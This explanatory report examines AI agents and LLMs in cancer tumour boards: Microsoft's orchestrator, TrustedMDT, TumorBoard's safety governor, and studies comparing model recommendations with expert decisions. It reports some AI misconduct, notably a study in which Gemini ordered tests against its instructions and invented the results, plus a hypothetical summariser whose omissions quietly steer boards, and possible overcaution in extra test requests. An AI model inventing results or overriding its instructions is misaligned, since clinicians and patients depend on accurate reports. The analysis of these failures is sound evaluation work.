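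That survey, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Evaluating cancer multidisciplinary team (MDT) meetings* (2026), collected answers from 1,455 people who attend these meetings. 87% agreed that meetings keep diagnosis and treatment in line with best practice, but 44% complained of referral forms with too little detail, 40% of missing pathology results and 37% of too little time. The respondents volunteered, so they may care more about meetings than their colleagues do. Even so, the coordinators Jalil and colleagues surveyed in 2010 also listed missing scan and pathology results among the main obstacles to a decision.

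An AI system that found missing results before the meeting would therefore be useful even if it never offered an opinion on a diagnosis. Staff were cautious about the idea. In written comments, 327 were open to trying AI, 281 were unsure and 85 disliked it. The most common concern was that hospitals should first get their basic computer systems working.

### Five arrangements for sharing the work with AI

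Hospitals can give an AI system some of the nine jobs and leave the rest to clinicians. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) treats AI as a member of the diagnostic team, with autonomy that varies with the problem, and makes the clinician responsible for defining each member's role. The five arrangements below are an unofficial working scale.

| Arrangement | What the AI system does | Jobs that have moved |
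|---|---|---|
| AI prepares | Gathers and summarises the records for a case that people have chosen | Assembling evidence |
| AI coordinates | Selects cases, requests missing results, sets the agenda and tracks referrals | Choosing cases, assembling evidence, and parts of running the discussion and following up |
| AI recommends | Proposes a diagnosis or plan for the team to adopt, change or reject | Drafting the conclusion, usually along with assembling evidence |
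| AI decides and a clinician may override | Issues a conclusion that takes effect unless a clinician intervenes | Stating the conclusion, and decision authority except for a veto |
| AI decides alone | Issues a conclusion that takes effect without a clinician's review | Stating the conclusion, and all decision authority over it |

Under the first arrangement, an AI system might summarise the BRCA2 patient's records because her oncologist had put her on the list. Under the second, it would put her on the list itself, detect that the laboratory had no family evidence and request it from the counsellor. Orchestrator software does this kind of work. AHRQ gives a simpler example of a program that flags brain scans with a suspected bleed so that radiologists read them sooner. The program changes the order of the work, but the radiologist still makes the diagnosis.

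The third and fourth arrangements can look identical on a screen. In both, the AI system might display "likely pathogenic" with its reasons and a button for the clinician to press. If nobody presses it, the woman has no diagnosis under the arrangement where the AI system only recommends, but where it decides subject to override, "likely pathogenic" goes into her record and the oncologist can act on it. A busy team that approves every recommendation unread could move from recommendation to decision by the AI system without changing any rule.

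The fifth arrangement already exists for narrow tasks. AHRQ's example is IDx-DR, which diagnoses diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, without a clinician checking its reading. Integrated diagnosis is a much broader task than looking for one disease. The BRCA2 team, for example, has to reconcile a tumour report, a variant report and a family tree.

Under all five arrangements, a clinician can still tell the patient the result, and a person or an organisation still has to answer for it. An AI system could make it easier or harder to draw out dissent. It could list the evidence against the conclusion the team favours, or its confident recommendation could make a doubtful nurse even less likely to speak.

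A hospital can also use different arrangements for different tasks in the same case. It might let an AI system decide alone which missing scan to request, but only recommend a diagnosis. Someone who knew only that the team was "AI-led" or "clinician-led" would then know very little about who did what.

### An AI system that only sets the agenda

The second arrangement looks safe because people keep all the authority to decide. Suppose the woman's hospital adopts it for its breast cancer meetings. The AI system writes the agenda and a one-page summary of every case but makes no recommendations. In the Royal College of Radiologists' survey, a typical breast meeting covered 61 to 80 patients in two to three hours, or one and a half to three minutes each.

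The woman's summary includes her scans and the variant report. The system also has the counsellor's letter, but leaves it out because letters to families rarely affect treatment. The board reads "likely pathogenic" and unanimously recommends olaparib. The information in the letter would have lowered the probability that the variant is pathogenic from 0.95 to 0.50 and ruled out the drug. The members were free to disagree, but nothing in the summary gave them a reason to.

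The system could have had the same effect by choosing which cases the team discussed. If it had sorted the woman into the routine group, her oncologist would have followed a standard protocol, and the counsellor would have had no meeting at which to object. Her place on the agenda might also matter. He cites a study of meetings with an average of 18 cases, in which the quality of presentations declined after the tenth. The study did not test the same case in different positions, so the argument that order matters is weaker than the argument that leaving out the letter does.

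Coordinators and presenting doctors already make such choices and also leave things out. But a colleague can ask a presenter what else is in the file, and the presenter may remember. An AI system that a hundred hospitals use could leave out the same kind of letter in all of them, and each board would see only its own summary, which would look complete.

The scale therefore describes who has formal authority, which is not always who determines the outcome. To find out whether a board controls its conclusions, a hospital could give a second group of clinicians the full files for a sample of cases. If they often reached a different conclusion because of something the summary had omitted, the AI system would be deciding more than its place on the scale suggests. Some disagreement would have other causes, because expert boards also differ when they see the same evidence.

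Simpler precautions would also help. The summary could list the documents it leaves out, and any member could be allowed to add one or to bring a "routine" case back to the full meeting. The chair could ask whether anyone knows of evidence missing from the summary. In the woman's case, that question would have been enough, provided the counsellor was in the room and willing to interrupt.

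## How AI systems coordinate a case

A cancer patient's scan reports, pathology reports, gene tests and letters often sit in different computer systems, and someone has to compile them into a page for the tumour board. An orchestrator can do much of this work. Microsoft's version, the Healthcare Agent Orchestrator, comes with ready-made agents for radiology, pathology, cancer staging, clinical guidelines and clinical trials, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Microsoft rolls out agentic AI orchestrator, begins with cancer care*. Hospitals can customise the agents.

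### One case, step by step

Suppose the woman with the BRCA2 variant is on the list for next week's meeting, and a clinical assistant asks Microsoft's orchestrator to prepare her case. *Demo* (Blondeel, Preston and colleagues, 2025), written by the Microsoft team that developed the software, describes how it works.

The assistant types the request into a Microsoft Teams chat. The orchestrator plans the work and calls only the agents that the case needs. A simple case might need only the agent that writes patient histories, while this woman's might also need the pathology, radiology and clinical trials agents. The agents share a memory, so the trials agent can use the tumour type that the pathology agent found. The orchestrator also keeps a log of intermediate results for staff to inspect.

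The history agent reads the record, extracts standard items such as the tumour's site, type and stage, its biomarkers and the treatments so far, and arranges them in a timeline with citations to the source documents. Dates cause trouble because a letter written in June may describe a scan from March, and a pathologist may amend a report once the sequencing result arrives. *TumorBoard* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system for brain tumours that stores the date of an event separately from the date someone wrote it down. An amended diagnosis replaces the earlier one in the timeline, but the system keeps both on file. Otherwise, an agent could read "oligodendroglioma" in a first report, miss the later sequencing result and look up the treatment for the wrong tumour.

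Another agent retrieves the guidelines. It has to include the conditions on each recommendation, because a guideline may recommend a drug only at a certain stage or after a certain treatment. The guideline agent in TumorBoard selects passages by the patient's age, general fitness, disease state and previous treatment, and records which version of the guideline each passage came from.

The software then checks whether the cited documents support the draft. In TumorBoard, the agents write their findings as short claims in a shared ledger, each linked to its evidence. The ledger rejects circular support. If one agent proposes a drug because the tumour is of a certain type, another agent cannot cite that proposal as evidence of the type. A recommendation takes the lowest confidence of any claim it depends on, so a plan that needs three claims with confidence of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 would have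 a confidence of 0.60. That is too high if the three could be wrong for unrelated reasons, since the chance that all three are right is then 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60, or about 0.51.

To resolve conflicts, TumorBoard has a "critic" agent that searches the draft for contradictions, outdated guidelines and missing evidence. When the critic challenges a claim, the agent that made it must supply new evidence, narrow the claim, lower its confidence or refer the question to a person. Finally, the system drafts a summary or plan. Microsoft's orchestrator can put its draft into Word or PowerPoint, and specialists can ask it further questions during the meeting.

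These checks could all miss the counsellor's letter. "Likely pathogenic" has a valid citation, the variant report, and nothing contradicts it unless an agent has already extracted the family's results from the letter. A citation check only detects unsupported statements, so finding omitted evidence requires a different check, such as a rule to ask the counsellor for family data whenever a variant report lacks it.

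### How Microsoft tested its summaries

Preparing cases by hand takes a long time. Blondeel and colleagues cite a pilot study of a chest cancer meeting in which radiologists reported preparing for an average of 82 minutes and pathologists for 144 minutes. An AI agent that wrote summaries as good as those prepared by hand would save some of that time.

To measure quality, the Microsoft team used the records of 71 patients whom molecular tumour boards had discussed. It compared the history agent's summary of each patient with the summary a clinician had given at the meeting, using a method called TBFact. An LLM breaks both summaries into short factual claims and labels each claim as being of high, medium or low importance. It then judges whether the other summary contains the claim fully, partly or not at all. This gives two scores, in which a partial match counts as half:

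recall = clinician's facts that the agent's summary contains ÷ all the clinician's facts

precision = agent's facts that the clinician's summary contains ÷ all the agent's facts

| Importance of the fact | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Low | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| All facts | 0.71 | 0.45 |

The agent captured 94% of the high-importance facts at least partly, but it is less clear how many it captured in full. Blondeel and colleagues call 0.84 the "strict" score, but if that score includes half marks for partial matches, as their description of the method suggests, the agent captured only about 74% in full. The clinicians' summaries contained 816 high-importance facts, so the agent missed about 49, or two for every three patients, and some of those could change a treatment.

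The low precision mostly reflects extra facts, not false ones. The agent's summaries contained about 61 facts per patient and the clinicians' about 22. The team found support in a patient's notes for 96.3% of the agent's facts, and most of the others combined information from several notes. This is good evidence that the agent rarely invents things. But a board with two or three minutes per patient may not read a summary nearly three times as long.

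The agent's instructions made a large difference. Recall for high-importance facts rose from 0.66 with a generic prompt to 0.84 with one that told the agent to work chronologically and prioritize items such as biomarkers and responses to treatment. Whoever writes that prompt therefore influences what the board reads about every patient, and probably does not attend its meetings.

A summary can also score highly without containing everything the board needs, because the test counts a fact as missing only if the clinician included it. If the woman's doctor had also left out the counsellor's letter, the agent would have lost no marks for omitting it. The importance labels are not very reliable either. The LLM's labels exactly matched those of medically trained reviewers in only 60% of cases, and the reviewers agreed with each other in only 66%.

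The team also excluded about a quarter of the facts in the clinicians' summaries because the available records did not support them. One was that a patient had felt tired during a round of chemotherapy. Some were probably in notes that the hospital had removed to protect privacy. Clinicians may have learned others by talking to patients, and an agent that reads only the record cannot supply those.

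All these figures are for the history agent working alone. Blondeel and colleagues did not test whether the orchestrator chooses the right agents, passes information between them correctly or resolves their conflicts.

On the scale of five arrangements, the history agent belongs under "AI prepares", because people choose the patients and the agent assembles their records. If a hospital also uses the guideline agent to draft a plan, the system moves to "AI recommends". In both cases the orchestrator coordinates other software and does not have to set the meeting's agenda or follow up with the counsellor about her results.

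Hospitals began using AI summaries without waiting for more evidence. AIwire (2025) quotes Mike Pfeffer, chief information officer at Stanford Health Care, as saying that Stanford sees 4,000 tumour board patients a year and that its clinicians already used AI summaries in those meetings. A GPT model on a secure service wrote the summaries before Stanford adopted the orchestrator. This shows that clinicians find the summaries useful enough to bring to a meeting, but not how often the summaries leave out something important.

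### TrustedMDT at Oxford

*Oxford-built multi-agent assistant for cancer care to be piloted* (University of Oxford, 2025) describes TrustedMDT, a system of three agents that Oxford researchers built with Microsoft's orchestrator. One agent summarises the patient's records, a second stages the cancer using international standards, and a third drafts a treatment recommendation. Each has its own sub-agents with access to particular data and tools. Andrew Soltan, the oncologist and engineer who leads the project, says this design reduces guessing because the system has to reason through guidelines and check its work against the patient's history.

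The order of the three tasks matters because an early mistake can affect the later steps. If the summary agent misses a scan that shows the cancer has spread, the staging agent may assign too early a stage, and the treatment agent may then propose an operation that cannot cure the patient. Each later step would be correct given the information it received. Sub-agents could catch the mistake only by checking the original records, not just the summary.

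The researchers planned to test the system in two phases at Oxford University Hospitals. In the first, they would run it on anonymised cases and compare its output with experts' decisions and doctors' preferences. In the second, clinicians would use it in simulated meetings, which would show whether it helps the discussion and gives correct answers. The system would not influence any real patient's care in either phase, and the university says further studies must follow before anyone can consider it safe enough for clinical use.

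Soltan, Patel and Sharma (2025) published a protocol for the evaluation, *The TrustedMDT multi-agent ai copilot for tumour boards*, in November, but Oxford does not appear to have published results from either phase. So there is no public evidence yet on how often the staging is right or whether the extra layers of agents reduce guessing. Any results will deserve independent confirmation because Microsoft supplies the orchestrator and part of the funding.

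TrustedMDT belongs under "AI recommends" because a human makes the final decision. Clinicians can question its reasons and add information during the meeting. *An AI Copilot for Cancer Care, from Oxford University* reports that the treatment agent uses American and European guidelines (from the NCCN and ESMO). A plan that follows them exactly could include a drug that NICE has not recommended, which the patient may be unable to get on the NHS, so clinicians will also need to check that the drugs are available.

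### A system with a chair and a safety governor

TumorBoard, the brain tumour system, has the most elaborate internal rules of the systems described here. Separate agents handle radiology, tissue pathology, molecular findings, guidelines and treatment, and each has limits on what it may do. For instance, the radiology agent cannot recommend a treatment, and the treatment agent cannot reinterpret a pathology slide.

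Before any recommendation leaves the system, a program called the safety governor checks that the necessary findings are present, that the evidence supports the claim, that the guideline is current and that no serious contradiction remains. It then marks the recommendation as supported, qualified, deferred or blocked. An agent called the chair writes the final note, including any disagreements and open questions. The chair cannot override a block, and unresolved conflicts go to a human.

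Liu and colleagues tested the system on 360 cases, some from public data and some that experts had written. Experts had mapped out the acceptable actions for each case, and the main score, F1, combines the share of those actions that the system proposed (recall) with the share of its proposals that were acceptable (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

TumorBoard scored 0.772, compared with 0.612 when the same underlying AI model answered directly and 0.708 when several agents discussed the case freely. Free discussion led to harmful recommendations in 8.7% of cases, compared with 3.9% for TumorBoard. Agents that share a model can repeat the same mistake to one another and appear to agree. The ledger is meant to expose this kind of agreement.

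Switching off the safety governor raised the rate of harmful recommendations from 3.9% to 11.7%. The governor also made the system hold back unnecessarily in another 4.3% of cases. In 1,000 cases, the governor would therefore prevent 78 harmful recommendations and add 43 needless referrals to a person. That seems worthwhile if a board will discuss the patient anyway, but less so in a service that has cut its meetings because it expected the software to handle routine cases.

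The researchers also tested the system with altered evidence. When they removed a decisive finding, the system withheld a recommendation in 84.2% of cases and made harmful recommendations in 5.8%. The rate of harmful recommendations was 6.1% when they gave one agent a false claim to submit and 7.2% when they substituted an outdated guideline. These tests are useful because real records have gaps and errors. But the governor can only check for findings that its rules require. If its rules for olaparib required a variant classification but no family evidence, the woman's variant report would satisfy them.

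There are good reasons not to rely on these numbers yet. The study did not compare the system with a real tumour board or use it in one. The paper doesn't name the AI model, and the code is due to be released later, so nobody else can repeat the tests yet. All six authors list computing or engineering departments. The results also seem inconsistent. The paper describes one comparison system, the "typed council", as TumorBoard without its safety governor, and reports an F1 of 0.741 and a harmful rate of 6.8% for it. Elsewhere, the figures for TumorBoard with "no governor" are 0.776 and 11.7%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Its appendix matches the headline figures to "placeholder" names, apparently left over from a template.

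The design is more convincing than the evidence for it. TumorBoard belongs under "AI recommends" even though it has a chair, because the chair runs a discussion among agents, and clinicians still decide what to do with the note.

### How the best agents can make a worse system

Choosing the best agent for each task, as a hospital assembling its own system might reasonably do, led to lower diagnostic accuracy in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used the records of 2,400 people who had come to an American emergency department with abdominal pain and had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or an inflamed bowel pouch. They divided diagnosis into requesting tests, labelling laboratory results as high, normal or low, and ranking the possible diagnoses.

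Eight LLMs first did all three tasks alone on 1,190 cases. The researchers then combined the top scorer for each task into a "best of breed" system, which diagnosed 67.7% of another 1,190 cases correctly. The most accurate multi-agent system reached 77.4%, and the most accurate single LLM reached 75.6%. The researchers selected those two using the same test cases, which slightly inflates their scores. But the best-of-breed system beat only two of the other 25 multi-agent systems and one of the eight single LLMs, so its poor result does not depend on which systems it is compared with.

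The way the researchers chose the agent that requested tests partly explains this. They scored each model by dividing the share of recommended kinds of test it requested by its average number of tests per patient. GPT-4o scored highest because it covered 64% of the recommended kinds with only about six tests per patient. The measure favors requesting fewer tests, and across all the systems it had almost no relationship with diagnostic accuracy. In the best-of-breed system, GPT-4o stopped too early in 7% of cases, often without the scan needed to diagnose pancreatitis.

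The diagnosing agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had earned its top score under easier conditions, working alone and able to request another test whenever it was unsure. In the combined system, it received whatever GPT-4o had collected, and the orchestrator ran the agents in a fixed order and could not return to an earlier one. In 13.9% of cases, Gemini tried to order tests against its instructions and then made up the results. The most accurate system did this in 0.4% of cases.

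That system used two of the same LLMs in roughly opposite roles, with Gemini requesting and interpreting the tests and GPT-4o making the diagnosis. Both LLMs could evidently do the work, and the problems occurred in the handover between them. That system got 174 cases right that the best-of-breed system got wrong. Invented results accounted for 81 of these errors, and too little information for another 63.

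Bedi and colleagues suspect that LLMs from different companies also lose information when they pass it to one another because they organise it differently. Systems made of three different LLMs had a lower median accuracy, 71% compared with 74% to 75% for the others. But the difference was not statistically significant in the study's corrected test, so this explanation is weaker than the one about missing tests.

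All the cases came from one hospital, every patient had one of four conditions, and the LLMs are old by 2026 standards. Newer models may invent far fewer results, but an agent that invented none would still need the missing scan. An orchestrator might solve this by letting the diagnosing agent send back a request for it, just as a clinical scientist with an incomplete file can telephone the counsellor. In a hospital, a system like this would recommend a diagnosis to a doctor. No doctor corrected the agents in the experiment, so the 67.7% is closer to what patients would get under "AI decides alone".

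A simpler safeguard is to tell the AI system to stop when information is missing. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026) describes a system for breast cancer meetings that proposes a treatment plan from a transcript of the discussion, so it also belongs under "AI recommends". Its instructions forbid inventing scans or pathology results and require the words "INSUFFICIENT INFORMATION" when necessary information is missing. These instructions are sensible, but Gemini's unauthorised tests show that an LLM doesn't always follow instructions. A separate check like TumorBoard's governor doesn't depend on the drafting agent following them.

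It is unclear whether a hospital needs several agents. In Bedi and colleagues' study, multi-agent systems were more accurate than single LLMs in only 53% of pairwise comparisons, and *Precision oncology* (2026), a review of AI systems for cancer care, treats the question as open for real clinical work. Few studies can settle it yet. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a review of 557 studies of medical agents, found that most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, old records and small expert evaluations.

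Products like Microsoft's have customisable agents, so a hospital could replace its radiology agent with one that reads scans more accurately. Its diagnoses could still get worse, because the new agent might leave out a detail that the staging agent had relied on. To find out, the hospital would have to test the whole system on complete cases each time it changed a part.

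## How closely AI conclusions match those of experts

A hospital that tests an AI system on complete cases needs something to compare its conclusions with. For tumour boards, researchers nearly always use the board's own decision. They give the AI system the information the board had, leave out the decision, and count how often the two agree. This share is the concordance:

concordance = cases in which the AI recommendation matches the team's decision ÷ all cases

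Concordance between AI and expert conclusions is hard to interpret because it depends on how good the expert team was, how varied the cases were and what the researchers counted as a match.

### Agreement with a board that may be wrong

Suppose the BRCA2 patient's board recommends olaparib because its summary leaves out the counsellor's letter. An AI system that makes the same recommendation from the same summary counts as a match, while a better system that finds the letter and advises against the drug counts as a miss. Concordance doesn't distinguish a model's mistakes from the board's, so researchers can mostly use disagreements to identify cases to re-examine.

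Expert boards also disagree with one another. Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, cite studies in which several teams reviewed the same pancreatic cancer cases. The teams differed notably over whether surgeons could remove the tumour and which treatment to recommend.

Molecular tumour boards have even more findings to disagree about. *Feasibility and outcome of reproducible clinical interpretation of high-dimensional molecular data* describes an experiment in which two independent boards received identical data on 40 patients with advanced cancer and no standard treatment left. Patients with both DNA and RNA results had a median of 309 molecular changes for the boards to consider. Earlier research had found that experts interpret the same findings differently even when a patient has only a few.

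The natural standard for an AI system is the rate at which good boards agree with each other. If two boards chose the same treatment for 75% of patients, a model that matched one of them 75% of the time would be doing as well as the other board. If the boards agreed on 95%, the same model would be doing much worse than the other board. The single-hospital studies below had no second board, so their figures can't be compared this way.

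### A rule that always answers "chemotherapy"

Jo and colleagues tested four LLMs on 107 cases that a team at one South Korean hospital had discussed in a year. The patients had cancers of the pancreas or bile ducts, including those inside the liver. Each model read a written summary and chose surgery, chemotherapy, radiotherapy, active surveillance or further evaluation. The researchers gave each model every case four times, always in a new chat session, to see whether its answer changed.

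| | First answer matches the team | Average over four answers | Most frequent answer matches | Later answers that differ from the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78 of 107 (72.9%) | 64.3% | 70 of 101 (69.3%) | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73 of 107 (68.2%) | 62.9% | 66 of 97 (68.0%) | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72 of 107 (67.3%) | 72.4% | 76 of 102 (74.5%) | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52 of 107 (48.6%) | 59.3% | 65 of 98 (66.3%) | 28.0% |
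| Always "chemotherapy" | 77 of 107 (72.0%) | 72.0% | – | 0% |

The last row shows a rule that always answers "chemotherapy", regardless of the patient's record. The team chose chemotherapy for 77 of the 107 patients, so this rule would match the team 72% of the time. On first answers, only GPT-4o did better, by one patient. Gemini 3 Pro's average over four answers beat the rule by less than half a percentage point.

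Gemini 3 Pro's 74.5% is also higher than the rule's score, but it comes from fewer cases because the researchers left out five in which Gemini had no single most frequent answer. The rule would score between 70.6% and 75.5% on the remaining 102, depending on the team's decisions in those five. Gemini was therefore at most four percentage points ahead of the rule and may have been behind it.

Researchers often correct for common answers with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

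kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Expected agreement is the agreement a model would reach by chance if it gave each answer as often as it did, but to randomly chosen patients. For the rule, observed and expected agreement are both 0.72, so its kappa is 0. For GPT-4o's first answers, expected agreement is about 0.52, which gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or roughly 0.43. Claude Sonnet 4.5's first answers had a kappa of 0.12.

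The models did more than guess the common answer, since they identified some of the 25 patients for whom the team chose surgery. The rule would have missed all 25. But the models identified these patients unreliably. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 0.40 to 0.52 for surgery and from 0.62 to 0.84 for chemotherapy, where the rule would also score 0.84. The models were weakest on surgery, the choice with the most serious consequences for a patient.

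Some of these disagreements are smaller than they look. Jo and colleagues classified each plan by its first treatment, so chemotherapy followed by surgery counted as chemotherapy. If the team recommended immediate surgery and the model recommended chemotherapy first to shrink the tumour, the study recorded a mismatch even though both plans included surgery.

### When the same model changes its answer

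When asked about the same case again, GPT-4o recommended a different kind of treatment from its first answer in 30% of comparisons, against 13% for Gemini 3 Pro. The top-ranked model also depended on which answer was scored. GPT-4o had the highest concordance on first answers and Gemini on most frequent answers, while Claude's concordance rose from 49% on first answers to 66% on most frequent answers.

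A hospital that tested each model only once could therefore buy the wrong one. Stability alone doesn't show that a model is accurate, since a rule that outputs "chemotherapy" for every patient is perfectly stable. Jo and colleagues used the consumer websites, where users can't control the settings that affect how much the answers vary. A hospital could control more of these settings in its own system, but it would still need to repeat the test after every update.

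In 17 of the 107 cases (16%), the first answers of all four models differed from the team's decision. None of these was among the 31 cases in which surgeons could not remove the tumour. There was less to disagree about in those 31 because surgery was not a realistic option. The 17 cases were more likely to involve pancreatic cancer, a cancer that had returned or was already under treatment, or little agreement within the team.

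That last association rests on just seven cases with low team agreement, and Jo and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. Still, it is plausible that models disagree with experts in cases where the experts are also unsure. A different answer in such a case is weak evidence that the model is wrong. The model's explanation doesn't help show whether it is right, because explanations were equally fluent for right and wrong recommendations. A clinician would have to check each stated fact against the original reports.

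### Newer models on liver tumours

In *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors*, Palzer, Genchev and colleagues (2026) tested newer models at the university hospital in Aachen, Germany. They used the tumor board's registration forms for 50 patients with bile duct cancer and 50 with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver.

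| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Always giving the board's most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bile duct cancer | 80% (kappa 0.69) | 56% (kappa 0.43) | 56% (kappa 0) |
| Hepatocellular carcinoma | 66% (kappa 0.60) | 38% (kappa 0.31) | 20% (kappa 0) |

GPT-5.4's 66% concordance on hepatocellular carcinoma is lower than GPT-4o's 73% in South Korea but much more impressive, because the Aachen board spread its decisions over nine kinds of treatment and chose none of them for more than ten of the 50 patients. Claude's 56% on bile duct cancer has almost the same kappa as GPT-4o's 73%. Kappa isn't a perfect way to compare studies, because it also depends on how researchers group the treatments, but it is much less misleading here than concordance alone.

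Claude disagreed with the board mainly because it requested more tests, which it did in 22 of the 50 bile duct cases, compared with three for the board. This could be excessive caution, since the instructions allowed such requests only when the tests were essential. But 38% of these patients had no tissue sample confirming their cancer, so some of the requests may have been reasonable. Either way, concordance doesn't distinguish between delaying treatment for another test and choosing the wrong treatment.

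Palzer and colleagues also followed up four bile duct cancer patients for whom the board chose surgery and GPT-5.4 did not. Surgeons removed the whole tumour in two of them, who had no serious complications and were still alive at follow-up. In the other two, surgeons found during the operation that they could not remove the tumour, and both patients later died. The board's decision may have given two people a chance of a cure and put two others through an operation that could not help them. Nobody knows how the four would have done on GPT-5.4's advice, and four patients are too few to show who judges better. Still, comparing outcomes comes closer to showing who was right than measuring again how often GPT-5.4 and the board agree.

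The study has other weaknesses. Each model was given each case only once, so it is unknown whether it would give the same answers again. The researchers entered all the cases in one chat, where earlier patients could have influenced later answers. The board made its decisions in 2022 and 2023, while the models came out in 2026 and may have been trained on later guidelines. A model could therefore lose marks for recommending what the same board would recommend today.

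### Routine and complex cases

Most of the published evidence concerns older models. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies published between January 2023 and November 2025, covering 3,845 patients. More than half of the models tested belonged to OpenAI's GPT family, from GPT-3.5 to o1.

Agreement was often high for common cancers with detailed guidelines. It was 93% in one study of prostate cancer and reached 94% for breast cancer. In sarcoma, a rare and varied group of cancers, agreement on complex cases was 20% to 60%. In brain tumours, GPT-4's recommendations matched those of experts in clear cases, but it tended to recommend treatment in doubtful ones where experts might have preferred to wait.

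Konzmann and colleagues call this pattern a complexity gradient. They warn that it is a trend across very different studies and that nobody has established its cause. Agreement for breast cancer alone ranged from 16% to 94%, depending partly on the model and the instructions it received. Studies that selected simpler cases also reported higher agreement. A proper test would vary case difficulty while keeping the model, instructions and scoring the same.

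If the pattern is real, high concordance is weaker evidence that an AI system could lead a team. Human meetings also add least in routine cases, where they rarely change the plan. A model that matches the board on routine cases could help decide which patients need little discussion, but that would not qualify it to settle the cases hospitals hold the meeting for.

The quality of the studies is also a problem. Only nine of the 31 repeated their questions, eight hid from the assessors whether a recommendation came from a model or a team, and four separated trivial disagreements from serious ones. In the other 27, a slightly different drug dose could count the same as a completely wrong treatment.

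Grading the errors distinguishes incomplete plans from bad ones, which a single concordance figure cannot do. Dehdab, Afat and colleagues (2026), in *When AI joins the table*, had two sarcoma experts score GPT-4o's recommendations for 138 patients at a German hospital. The types of treatment fully matched the board's in 63.8% of cases. In another 24.6%, GPT-4o got a key treatment right but left out another or added an unjustified one. In the remaining 11.6%, its proposal was inappropriate or contradicted guidelines.

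The experts also found that GPT-4o had wrongly assumed one patient had already had surgery. It therefore recommended postoperative radiotherapy, when the patient needed treatment before surgery. A reader who saw only the recommendation might mistake the error for a difference of medical opinion.

In *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making*, Farzaliyeva, Ramazanoglu and colleagues (2026) graded agreement and safety in 300 cases from a Turkish hospital. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 the full text of a treatment guideline with each case, and it chose the same treatment category as the tumor board in 85.0% of cases. MedGemma, a smaller Google model trained on medical data, was not given the guideline and matched the board in 70.3% or 73.5% of cases, depending on a setting that controls how much its answers vary.

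This comparison can't show whether Gemini did better because it is a stronger model or because it had the guideline. The weakness on surgery appeared again. When the board chose surgery or a similar procedure, MedGemma's recommendation matched the board's in only 11% or 22% of cases. Two senior board members, who did not know which model had written each recommendation, rated 83.7% of Gemini's recommendations as safe. They considered the rest, about one in six, potentially risky or harmful. That is a lot for a system that nobody checks, but it may be manageable for one that prepares a draft.

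### OpenTumorBoard

A real tumour board produces a whole plan, such as a drug, a repeat scan in three months and an operation only if the tumour shrinks, rather than choosing from a list of five or six treatments. *OpenTumorBoard* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could produce such plans, using YouTube recordings of 219 tumour board meetings that contained 611 real cases.

Software transcribed the meetings, and GPT-5.4 extracted a summary of each case, the slides and the board's conclusion. Li and colleagues then removed statements that revealed the decision, such as the result of an operation the board had yet to approve. They reserved 184 of the 611 cases for the final test. Fourteen models each received the summary and slides, wrote an imaginary discussion among specialists and stated a conclusion.

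Discussion lets board members correct each other's suggestions, whereas a model has to make and correct them by itself. In one recorded case, a board member suggested more radiotherapy for a man with prostate cancer. The suggestion was withdrawn after the radiation oncologist pointed out how large a dose the man had already received. After 32 turns of discussion, the board agreed to monitor him instead.

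Another LLM compared each model's conclusion with the board's and scored it from 1 to 5. A 5 means the conclusion preserves every decision and condition. A 3 means the overall plan is right but one important part is wrong or missing. A 2 means the patient would receive a meaningfully different course of care, and a 1 means the model rejects the board's main recommendation or gives none.

Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.6 shared the highest average grade, 2.78. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each averaged 2.53, and the weakest model averaged 1.43. These are average grades on a scale that starts at 1, so 2.78 does not mean 56% agreement. It could come from many plans with one important fault or from a mixture of excellent and very bad plans.

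Li and colleagues found that models that wrote more tended to score higher, and they suggest that longer discussions help. But Qwen3.8-Max, which wrote the most, averaged 2.57, while Gemini 3.7 Flash shared first place with about a quarter as much text. Stronger models may instead tend to write more.

They also put individual questions from the meetings to nine models that anyone can download and run. The best, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaged 3.43 out of 5 for how well its answers matched the specialists'. The judging LLM found a critical error, such as an invented decisive fact or an unsafe suggestion, in 5.6% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers. With about 26 questions per case, that is roughly 1.5 critical errors per case, though colleagues might catch some of them in a real meeting. For questions about clinical trials, 31.5% of the answers contained an unsupported claim, but there were only 73 such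 questions.

These scores may be too harsh or too generous, because nobody has yet checked the judging LLM's grades against those of clinicians. Three doctors checked 15 cases and found that GPT-5.4 had extracted the boards' conclusions faithfully, but this validated only the reference answers, not the grades. The grading rules also treat the board's conclusion as complete, so if the board forgot to propose a test for inherited variants, a model that proposed one could lose marks.

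Public recordings are probably not typical of hospital meetings. Hospitals may be more willing to publish instructive or unusual cases than routine ones, which would make the test harder than everyday work. But some models may have seen text from the same videos in training, which would make the test easier.

The most important gap is that Li and colleagues did not ask a second board to discuss the same cases, so nobody knows what experts would score on this scale. Boards often differ, so experts would probably score well below 5. The results show that current models do not reliably reproduce a board's plan, but they do not show how far the models are behind another group of specialists.

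The results also leave out GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, which are among the newest models. None of the hospital studies above included them either. A newer model may well do better, but a high score on other benchmarks wouldn't show by how much.

### Rare diseases with a confirmed answer

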